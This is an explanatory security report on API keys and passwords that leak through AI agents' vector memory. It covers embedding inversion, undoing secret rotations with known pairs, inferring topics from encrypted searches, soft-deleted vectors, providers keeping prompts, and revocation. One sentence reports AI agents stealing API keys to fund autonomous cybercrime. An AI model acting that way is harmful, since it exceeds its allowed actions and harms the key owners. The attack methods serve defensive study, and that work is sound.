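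The rotation that turned record 1 in the toy store from (0.80, 0.60, 0) into (0, 1, 0) also turns record 3, the timeout note, from (0.28, 0.96, 0) into (−0.60, 0.80, 0), and leaves record 4, on release notes, at (0, 0, 1). If a thief has the rotated embeddings and knows the text of records 3 and 4, perhaps because Priya helped to write them, the thief can embed both texts with the public model. This gives the thief two pairs, each made up of an original embedding and its rotated version.

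Only one rotation and its mirror image fit those two pairs. Reversing the rotation turns (0, 1, 0) back into (0.80, 0.60, 0), the true embedding of the record with Dana's key. Reversing the mirror image gives (−0.35, 0.94, 0), which the thief can reject because no text in the toy store has a negative score for access. The thief can now run an ordinary inversion attack on record 1.

With real embeddings, the attacker puts the known originals in the columns of a matrix E and their transformed versions in the columns of V′. The attacker then looks for the matrix R̂ that makes

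‖R̂E − V′‖²

as small as possible. This is ordinary least squares, which a laptop can solve quickly even when noise makes a perfect fit impossible. According to *Embedding Inference Attack*, ALGEN also aligns two sets of embeddings by learning a linear map, and a rotation is itself a linear map.

Kurilenko tested this on a system that compresses embeddings to half their length and then applies one secret rotation. Recovering the rotation took about half as many pairs as the original embedding had dimensions, or 384 pairs for an embedding of 768 numbers. The attacker could then identify the stored paragraph 99.8% of the time if it was in a reference collection they already had. Dana's key wouldn't be in any such collection, but an attacker looking for a password could build one by inserting common passwords into a likely sentence.

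### How many pairs the published schemes withstand

*Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (Nouyep, Puys and Salva, 2026) studies schemes that give each access policy (a rule about who may see a set of records) its own secret transform. If Dana's records and Priya's queries go through different transforms, the similarities between them become meaningless, so the search doesn't return Dana's records to Priya.

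The experiment used medical questions and answers divided among nine policies. Without access control, every query returned at least one record the user wasn't allowed to see, and about 86% of all returned records were unauthorised. With any of the transforms, both figures fell to zero. A filter on the user named in the metadata would also keep Priya from retrieving unauthorised records, but the database would have to enforce it.

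The researchers then gave a dishonest user some matched pairs of original and transformed embeddings from someone else's policy. They counted how many pairs the user needed to recover the originals well enough that at least 80% of the top ten search results were right, and how many to forge a query that the other policy's records would match equally well. The table shows both counts for the researchers' own implementation of each scheme. The recovery column covers three embedding models, with 384, 768 and 1,024 numbers per embedding.

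| Scheme | Pairs to recover originals | Pairs to forge queries (384 numbers) | Pairs to forge queries (1,024 numbers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trans-RAG: secret rotation with noise and a slight distortion | 300–400 | 500 | 1,800 |
| One shared rotation plus a secret added coordinate | 200–300 | 300 | 300 |
| Scale-and-perturb encryption | 300–400 | 500 | 1,200 |
| Trans-RAG plus the added coordinate | 200–400 | 500 | 1,800 |

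Combining two schemes did not make the attack harder. Longer embeddings did not make the originals harder to recover either, probably because real embeddings vary mainly along a limited number of directions. In the model that produces embeddings of 1,024 numbers, 291 directions accounted for 90% of the variation, so a few hundred pairs covered most of what affects the search.

That explanation also limits what we can conclude about credentials from the result. The remaining 10% of the variation may include the slight differences between keys, and an attacker with 400 pairs would have a poor estimate of how the transform affects that part. About 1,000 independent pairs would determine the whole transform if there were no noise. When noise is added, more pairs improve the estimate of the transform but can't remove the noise from Dana's record. In the tests, noise and distortion limited the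 recovered results to between 86% and 94% of the correct top ten, even with 3,500 pairs.

Getting several hundred pairs from someone else's policy is hard. The researchers assume that the user colludes with the company hosting the database, and they say the test measures how much protection remains once pairs have leaked. In a small team, though, much of an agent's memory may be text that others can also read, such as project documentation. An attacker who knows which embedding belongs to which document gets a pair from each one.

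Nouyep and colleagues also found a leak that requires no pairs. They ran k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, on the transformed embeddings and compared the clusters with the true policies. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the clusters scored 0.97 to 1.00, compared with about 0.001 for unprotected embeddings. Each transform moves its records to a different region, which separates the policies but also reveals which records belong together. Creating a separate policy for records with credentials would therefore help a thief single them out.

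### Changing, dividing and storing the secret

Nouyep and colleagues suggest changing the secret regularly so that no attacker collects many pairs for the same transform, but they did not test this. They also suggest having a trusted server check every query before it reaches the database, which would stop users from submitting forged queries directly.

Kurilenko's SHARD method uses many secret rotations instead of one. It leaves a short part of each embedding unrotated for a rough first search, uses that part to sort the records into cells, and rotates the rest with a different secret matrix in each cell. If an attacker knows both the original and rotated versions of an embedding, that pair helps only within its own cell. With one cell, 32 pairs were enough to match nine out of ten rotated remainders to their originals, while with 256 cells the attacker needed 8,192 pairs spread across the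 store.

SHARD also reduced what vec2text could recover. Hiding the matrices cut word overlap on GTR-base from 0.67 to 0.24, but a longer unrotated part and just eight known pairs restored much of the overlap. Kurilenko says the method gives no cryptographic guarantee.

His results also show that changing the secret doesn't stop an attacker from matching old records to new ones. When he gave SHARD new matrices, the unrotated part and the length of the rotated part stayed the same, and either one was enough to match over 99.9% of the remaining records between the old and new versions. An attacker who knew the text of some records under the old secret would therefore know their new embeddings, and could start again with a full set of pairs.

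An attacker who has the rotation matrix can reverse the rotation without any pairs. *Ghost Vectors* (2026) tested a random rotation on 500 embeddings of 768 numbers each, with an attacker who could read the server's configuration files, where the matrix was stored. Vec2text scored 0.073 for text overlap on the rotated embeddings and 0.215 after the attacker reversed the rotation, about the same as the 0.207 it scored on unprotected embeddings. Because the scores are low even without protection, the test is weak evidence about whether an attacker could recover exact strings. It does show that rotation doesn't protect embeddings from an attacker who also steals the matrix, so the operator should keep the two on separate systems.

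### Topics from encrypted searches

Even when encryption hides the embeddings, the text and the queries, the host can sometimes still see which records each search returns. Related records tend to appear in the same results, so after enough searches the host can group them by subject.

Four searches of the toy store with k = 2 show how this works. Dana's questions about the key and the timeout and Priya's question about the billing token all return records 1 and 3. Priya's general question about logins returns records 1 and 2. The host measures how closely two records are related by dividing the number of searches that returned both by the number that returned either. Records 1 and 3 score 3/4, records 1 and 2 score 1/4, and records 2 and 3 score 0. The host can't read any of the records but can tell that 1 and 3 probably concern the same thing.

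*More Than You Expect!* turns this into an attack called SAGE, which builds a network of records from these scores, divides it into groups, and tries to name the subject of each group. One version uses only an estimate of how common each subject is in the store. The other starts from the known subjects of 1% of the records and extends them to related records.

The researchers tested both versions on four collections, with 2,000 searches that each returned 100 records. The table shows the share of records that each method assigned to the right category. The last column gives the results of the same test with Quiver, a search system that encrypts embeddings by scaling and perturbing them.

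| Collection | Categories | Always guessing the commonest | SAGE with estimated proportions | SAGE with 1% known | SAGE with 1% known, encrypted store |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 4 | 45.1% | 66.9% | 84.3% | 84.2% |
| Questions from Yahoo Answers | 10 | 31.8% | 36.1% | 64.9% | 64.7% |
| Medical exam questions | 21 | 9.6% | 7.3% | 47.0% | 46.9% |
| Photographs | 100 | 5.3% | 1.9% | 27.8% | 27.1% |

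The attack did worse than always guessing the most common category on two of the four collections when it had only estimated proportions. It could still find groups in those two collections but gave them the wrong names. Knowing 1% of the records corrected much of this mislabelling. Even simply copying the subject of the most closely related known record was right 79.8% of the time on the news articles.

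The encryption made almost no difference. At the strongest perturbation, the encrypted search found only 69% to 77% of the true nearest records, but the records it returned were still related to each other. Adding more noise to the embeddings therefore makes the search less accurate but does not hide the subjects.

An agent that retrieves three records at a time would reveal less per search than these tests, which returned 100. But schemes that add heavy noise often fetch hundreds of candidates and then rerank them, which gives the host long lists. The host doesn't need to wait long either, because with 1% of the records known and 100 searches instead of 2,000, SAGE still correctly labelled 80.0% of the news articles that had appeared in the results.

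Giving records new identifiers from time to time would disrupt the attack if the host couldn't link the old identifiers to the new ones. The researchers tested this only as an idealised case. Schemes that hide which records a search returns prevent the attack entirely, but only if the operator also hides which records the agent fetches afterwards. If the agent asks the same host for the text of particular records, the host learns their identifiers anyway.

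### What a topic is worth

Knowing that a record concerns logins doesn't reveal any characters of a password. SAGE infers categories without reconstructing text, and its categories were broad, such as sport or business. Nobody has shown that it can identify records containing credentials, which would be a small and unusual category in most stores.

Still, an attacker who knows the subject of each record can narrow the search. Suppose that 20 of 10,000 records contain credentials, and that 300 records about logins and access include 18 of them. A record chosen at random from those 300 has a 6% chance of containing credentials, compared with 0.2% across all 10,000. If the attacker has also recovered the embeddings, testing 10 million passwords against one record costs about $20 at the 2023 price. Testing all 10,000 records would cost $200,000, while testing the 300 would cost $6,000 and leave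 out only two of the records with credentials.

An operator can find stored credentials by clustering embeddings, and a thief can do much the same. Embeddings sanitised with a secret rotation form exactly the same clusters as the originals. The thief needs one or two known records to tell which cluster concerns logins. Priya could supply one by telling the agent a made-up password and noting when it saved the record.

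The table pairs each attacker with the main kinds of sanitisation. The assumptions are that the agent's memory stores all users' records together, that the operator has not encrypted the text, and that any secret matrix or decryption key is on a separate system.

| Attacker | Gaussian noise | Shadow queries | Secret transform | Full encryption of embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks the agent | Can retrieve the credential | Can retrieve the credential | Can retrieve the credential, unless users have separate transforms | Can retrieve the credential |
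| Reads the text column | Reads the credential | Reads the credential | Reads the credential | Reads the credential |
| Has only the embeddings and uses ordinary vec2text | Recovers some words | Recovers much of the questions, with the credential only if a question contains it | Recovers very little | Recovers nothing |
| Has only the embeddings and adapts to the defence | Recovers much ordinary wording and may guess common passwords; random keys untested | Untested | Sees which records are alike, and can undo the transform with enough known pairs | Recovers nothing without the decryption key |
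| Hosts the search and watches the results | Can infer topics | Can infer topics | Can infer topics | Can infer topics if the scheme reveals which records it returns |

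## Whether cleaning the store removes every copy

Suppose Dana learns on 12 March that the agent saved her payments key, and she deletes record 1. The store stops returning the record, so Priya's questions no longer retrieve it. But the key may still exist in at least five other places:

1. The database may have marked the embedding and text as deleted but left them on the disk.
2. The agent may have copied the key into a summary or another record.
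3. A session that read the record may still be running.
4. Backups and logs made before 12 March may contain the record.
5. The companies that run the language model and the embedding model received the text and may have kept it.

Redacting the key and embedding the record again leaves existing copies of the key in place. If the agent had replaced the key with a placeholder before saving the record, the key would not have reached the store or its backups.

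### Vectors marked as deleted

Many vector databases search with a hierarchical navigable small world (HNSW) graph, which links each embedding to a few of its near neighbours. A search starts at one embedding and keeps moving to the linked neighbour closest to the query until no neighbour is closer than the current embedding. The database therefore compares the query with only a small share of the records.

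Suppose the toy store's graph links record 4 to record 2, record 2 to record 1, and record 1 to record 3. Dana's question about the timeout has the embedding (0, 1, 0). A search that starts at record 4 (similarity 0) moves to record 2 (0.28), record 1 (0.60) and then record 3 (0.96), which is the right answer. If the database had erased record 1 without repairing the links, the search would have stopped at record 2. Repairing the links takes work, so many databases use soft deletion instead. They hide the record from the results but leave its embedding in the graph, where searches can still pass through it.

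*Ghost Vectors* tested whether an attacker could recover soft-deleted embeddings from the database's files. The researchers stored 5,000 Wikipedia articles in each of three systems and deleted 500. They extracted all 500 deleted embeddings, essentially unchanged, from ChromaDB's index file. The FAISS index they tested has no delete function, so every embedding stays in it. They could not read Weaviate's file format, but its folder grew from 52.5 to 55.4 megabytes after the deletion, which suggests the deleted embeddings were still there.

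They then tried to learn what the deleted items had contained. Three of the tests in the table used text, which they reconstructed with vec2text, and two used images.

| Deleted items | Type | What the attack recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia biographies | Text | 25.5% of people's names, 46.4% of places |
| Invented clinical records | Text | 49.9% of surnames, 28.0% of diagnoses, no birth dates or record numbers |
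| Real intensive-care notes | Text | Almost nothing until the researchers retrained the attack on medical text |
| Photographs of 158 people | Images | The person's identity in 99.2% of cases |
| Tissue samples of two types | Images | The tissue type in every case |

In the image experiments, the researchers trained a classifier on the embeddings of other photographs of the same people, which were still in the store. The classifier matched each deleted photograph to a person but did not rebuild the picture. An attacker couldn't identify a random API key this way, because there are no other examples of it to learn from.

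None of the tests used credentials. The closest items were birth dates and medical record numbers, which, like credentials, have to be exact, and the attack recovered none of them. A short memory record might be easier to reconstruct than these texts, since vec2text works best on short passages. Deletion leaves the embedding on disk unchanged, so the earlier evidence on inversion still applies to it.

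Redaction can make a password easier to guess if the database keeps the old embedding. Suppose the operator changes Omar's record to "Password for the orders database: [removed]". Someone who copies the database's files gets both the exact wording around the password and the embedding of the original record. They can then check common passwords against the old embedding without first reconstructing the wording. Nobody appears to have tested this attack.

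### Destroying the encryption key

*Ghost Vectors* proposes epoch key rotation, which makes a deleted embedding unreadable without removing it from the graph. Each user has an encryption key for the current period, or epoch. When a user requests deletion, the system encrypts the embeddings with that key, destroys the key and creates a new one for later records. It also signs a statement that an auditor can check.

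Encrypting 500 deleted embeddings took 2.5 milliseconds, and vec2text recovered nothing from them. Search then found 90.4% of the correct top ten results, compared with 100% after soft deletion, because the encrypted embeddings stayed in the graph as meaningless numbers.

The method doesn't protect embeddings copied before the rotation, including those in old backups. The operator must also destroy the encryption key properly. If the key is in a SQLite database, an ordinary delete command only marks the space as free, so an attacker may be able to recover the key from the file.

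Deleted text can survive in the same way. *Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) reports that version 2.2.1 of the memory product Mem0 writes the text of a deleted memory into a history table. If Dana's agent used that version, deleting record 1 would create another plain-text copy of her key.

### Summaries written from the record

An agent that reads Dana's message may write a summary of the day, then use that summary to update a project profile. If both contain the key, deleting the original record leaves two copies that Priya can still retrieve. In the earlier canary tests, memories reduced to main facts still revealed some of the planted tokens.

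Ameur and colleagues planted secrets, such as door codes, in long conversations and had language models write memories from those conversations. They then deleted the messages that contained the secrets and gave an attacker the system's current encryption keys and every file, including backups. The table shows how many secrets the attacker recovered. LinEra is the researchers' own method.

| Method of deletion | Memories written by a 1.5-billion-parameter model | Memories written by a 7-billion-parameter model |
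|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deletion | 35 of 35 | 70 of 71 |
| Destroying the encryption key for the record or epoch | 22 of 35 | 67 of 71 |
| LinEra | 0 of 35 | 0 of 71 |

The middle row may overstate the risk to credentials. The smaller model copied the exact secret into another memory in 14 of 35 cases and its topic in 22, so the 22 secrets counted as recovered seem to include some for which only the topic survived. Even so, 14 of 35 is a large share for strings that must be exact to work.

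LinEra makes the encryption key of each memory depend on the keys of everything the agent used to write it. If S is the system's secret and t is a record's tag, the key for an original message is

k = F(S, t)

and the key for a memory written from records 1 to m is

k = H(k₁, k₂, …, kₘ, F(S, t))

The function H mixes its inputs into a new key. Without k₁, nobody can compute the key for a summary written from record 1, or for a profile written from that summary.

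To forget record 1, the operator "punctures" S, replacing it with a new secret that can compute F for every tag except that of record 1. Suppose the tags are 00, 01, 10 and 11. The system derives one value from S for tags that start with 0 and another for tags that start with 1, then derives each record's value from the one that matches its tag. Each step uses a hash function, which nobody can practically run backwards. To forget the record tagged 01, the system keeps the value for 00 and the value for tags that start with 1, and erases S and everything else. It can still compute the values for 00, 10 and 11, but not for 01.

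Because LinEra encrypts every memory from the start, old backups become unreadable too. This works only if the backups don't include the earlier version of S, so the operator must store S separately. LinEra also doesn't protect the key if Dana repeated it in another message or someone copied it out of the system before she deleted it.

The method also erases harmless memories, because it treats everything the model saw while writing a memory as a source. If the operator forgets a random share p of the messages, a memory written from f messages survives with a probability of about

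(1 − p)ᶠ

With p = 1%, the chance of losing the memory is about 4% when f = 4 and about 75% when f = 137. The researchers measured similar losses. Forgetting 1% of the messages erased 3.8% of memories when the 7-billion-parameter model wrote from four messages at a time, and 73.0% when it summarised whole sessions and also read earlier summaries.

Removing one credential would usually erase far fewer memories. One of the researchers' tests used a history of 2,795 messages. If each memory drew on 137 of them, forgetting one random message would erase about 5% of the memories. The agent can then rewrite the lost summaries from the remaining messages, with one model call for each affected session.

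### A session that is still running

Deleting a record doesn't remove it from a session that has already loaded it. The conversation still contains the text, and the agent's plans and summaries may too. The model also keeps a cache of numbers computed from the text to avoid processing the same text again.

In *Forgetting Without Restarting*, Yao, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of making a running agent forget a piece of information. They gave an agent based on Llama 3.1 8B the information, such as a home address or an identifier returned by a tool, and let it continue working. They then tried to remove the information and gave the agent a task that could reveal it. They counted a leak if the information appeared in the agent's answer, in a request to a tool or in something the agent saved to memory. The table shows the share of sessions with a leak in three sets of tests.

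| Action | LongMemEval | ToolSandbox | AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 86% | 100% | 97% |
| Delete the memory record | 86% | 100% | 97% |
| Tell the agent to forget | 38% | 72% | 0% |
| Remove the original text but keep summaries and plans | 84% | 94% | 39% |
| Rerun the session without the target | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Deleting the memory record made no difference to the running session, so Dana's agent could use the key again or save it back to the store she had just cleaned. Telling the agent to forget the target didn't remove it either. When the researchers asked six different questions, including what the agent had been told to forget, at least one answer revealed the target every time in all three sets. The instruction seemed to work on AgentDojo only because the task didn't call for the target.

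Yao and colleagues propose selective replay, which returns the session to the point just before the target entered and repeats the later steps without it. If the target entered at step τ of T, the agent must repeat T − τ + 1 steps, so a key that entered at step 31 of 40 requires repeating 10. In the tests, selective replay stopped every leak and recomputed an average of 133 tokens, compared with 1,235 for rerunning the whole session.

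Credentials are easier to remove than most private information because the operator can search for the exact string. Yao and colleagues also tried removing the target's exact text from the whole transcript, including summaries, and rebuilding the session. This stopped the leaks too, but it failed when the target was a preference, because the agent had paraphrased the preference and continued to act on it. Dana could also close the session, provided she first removes the key from any summaries the next session will load.

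The researchers got similar results when they repeated their main tests on two other small models, but they did not test large commercial ones. None of these methods can take back a key that the agent has already sent to an outside service.

### Backups and logs

Suppose the operator backs up the store every night and keeps each backup for 30 days. The agent saved Dana's key on 3 March, so the nine backups made from 3 to 11 March contain it, and the last of these expires on 10 April. If the operator restores any of them before then, the deleted record returns to the live store. To prevent this, the operator would need to keep a list of deletions and repeat them after every restoration.

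Logs can contain the same text as the store. A team may record prompts and tool calls to investigate errors, and those records often have their own retention period. Once someone has found the key, the operator can search its logs for it, but the search has to cover every place where the agent's software writes logs.

### Deleting everything from a commercial agent

Users of a commercial agent can't inspect its backups or internal databases, so they must rely on its deletion controls. *FORGETMENOT* tested these controls on five agents. The researchers gave each agent personal details about two invented users, deleted all chats and saved memories, waited 48 hours, and then asked for the details.

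All five agents still disclosed some of the information. The first two columns of figures in the table show how often direct questions retrieved the correct detail after ordinary conversations, with saved memories intact and after complete deletion. Replika's figure before deletion is calculated from the average of the five agents. The last column averages all the tests after deletion, including those in which users had pasted in text with phrases such as "remember this".

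| Agent | Direct questions, before deletion | Direct questions, after deletion | All tests, after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 35.0% | 26.7% | 17.8% |
| Replika | about 26% | 13.4% | 15.4% |
| Copilot | 24.8% | 23.8% | 10.4% |
| Gemini | 10.3% | 0.0% | 3.7% |
| Claude | 10.1% | 0.6% | 2.1% |

Deletion barely changed Copilot's disclosure rate after ordinary conversations, but reduced it from 33.3% to 1.9% after users pasted in text. The researchers couldn't see inside the agents, so they couldn't tell where the remaining information came from. Some answers may have been lucky guesses, since details such as relationship status have few possible values. Disclosure might also have fallen further after a longer wait, because providers say deletions can take time to spread through their systems.

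The audit did not include API keys. After deletion, the agents disclosed identifiers such as phone numbers much less often than life events, but they had also stored fewer identifiers. The results therefore don't show how often a deleted key would reappear, but a user who deletes everything can't assume that it won't.

### Copies held by AI providers

Each time the agent retrieved record 1, it sent the text to its language model. If an outside company runs the model, that company received the key. An outside embedding service would have received it too, when the agent saved the record. Dana can't search these companies' systems or erase anything from them herself.

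Between July and November 2026, researchers at Dragos, an industrial security company, tested what happens to text sent to AI providers. According to Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof*, the team, led by HD Moore, sent nearly two million prompts containing canaries, including unique web links and keys to Amazon cloud accounts that the team monitored. According to UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*, each secret went to one provider in a single request, so the team could trace any later use to that request.

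Attackers stole prompts from at least three companies that host AI models. In the most serious case, they took a couple of hundred Amazon keys, tested some within hours, and used them for tens of thousands of requests. They looked for stored files and more secrets, and created user accounts to keep their access. Some stolen prompts came from requests the provider had rejected before they reached the model, so Moore concluded that the attackers were copying text as it entered the provider's systems.

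Many providers offer zero data retention. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) defines this as not keeping prompts or responses after processing a request. OpenRouter, which passes prompts to many providers, defines it as no routine storage, with an exception for suspected child sexual abuse material. Such a promise doesn't stop an intruder from copying a prompt as it arrives. Moore also says that a privacy setting "only binds the first hop", so another company further along the route may not honour that promise.

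In the experiment, systems at a Chinese AI laboratory opened secret links from about two-thirds of the prompts sent to its models with a request for no data collection or zero retention. *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* reports that someone in China opened one link 24 days after the team sent it. In response, OpenRouter dropped three providers and withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints, some as a precaution, according to Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft*.

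The experiment shows that attackers collect keys from prompts and use them. It didn't test agent memories or embedding requests, but the result is relevant to stored keys because an agent that retrieves one sends it in a prompt. The results don't give a theft rate for keys, because many of the prompts may have contained links instead. They also don't show that every AI provider leaks.

### Cancelling the credential

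A credential differs from most private information because its owner can make every copy worthless. Unlike a leaked diagnosis, which remains true, a leaked key works only while the service accepts it. If Dana revokes her key at the payments service, the copies in the index, the summaries, the backups and the providers' logs all stop working, even those she can't find or doesn't know about.

Revocation matters most when a key has spread too far for anyone to delete every copy. SC Media's *12K hardcoded API keys and passwords found in public LLM training data* describes one key that appeared 57,029 times across 1,871 subdomains in a public collection of web pages. Removing all those copies would be almost impossible, but the owner could make them useless by revoking the key.

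Deleting a key without revoking it can leave a working copy behind. ITPro's *GitHub is awash with leaked AI company secrets* reports that the security company Wiz found a Hugging Face token in a deleted copy of a code project, and that the token still gave access to about a thousand private models.

Dana would normally create a new key, give it to the programs that need it, and then cancel the old one. If she thinks an attacker already has the key, she should cancel it first, even if this interrupts the service. Omar would have to change his database password and replace it anywhere else he had used it. They should still clean the memory afterwards, because the agent might otherwise keep trying the old key, and an attacker who read the record would still learn what the key was for.

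### When revocation comes too late

Dana can revoke the key only if she knows or suspects that it has leaked. Someone who copies a backup leaves no trace in the agent's memory. The operator can plant a canary among the real records and watch for attempts to use it. An attempt would show that someone had taken data from the store. But if nobody uses the canary, the operator still can't be sure the store is safe, because an attacker may have taken other records or not tried the canary yet.

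A leaked key may keep working for weeks after someone is warned about it. KrebsOnSecurity's *xAI Dev Leaks API Key for Private SpaceX, Tesla LLMs* (2025) describes an xAI employee who published a key that gave access to at least 60 private models. GitGuardian alerted the employee on 2 March 2025, but the key still worked on 30 April. GitGuardian then contacted xAI's security team, and the repository disappeared within hours, although removing a repository doesn't cancel a key that someone has already copied.

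Attackers can act much faster than this. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes attackers who stole 53 canary keys for Amazon's cloud from decoy servers over six days and tried to use each one within ten seconds of stealing it. *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* (Cybernews) describes another campaign, in which AI agents stole keys from exposed AI applications, checked that they worked, and used them to pay for further attacks. Attackers can test keys for popular cloud services automatically, so a payments key might take longer to exploit, but Dana can't count on having time to replace it.

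Revoking a key also doesn't undo what an attacker has already done with it. The attackers in the Dragos experiment created their own user accounts, which could keep working after the owner revoked the stolen key. Dana should check the payments service's records from 3 March onward, when the agent saved her key, for unfamiliar accounts, new keys and unexpected transactions.
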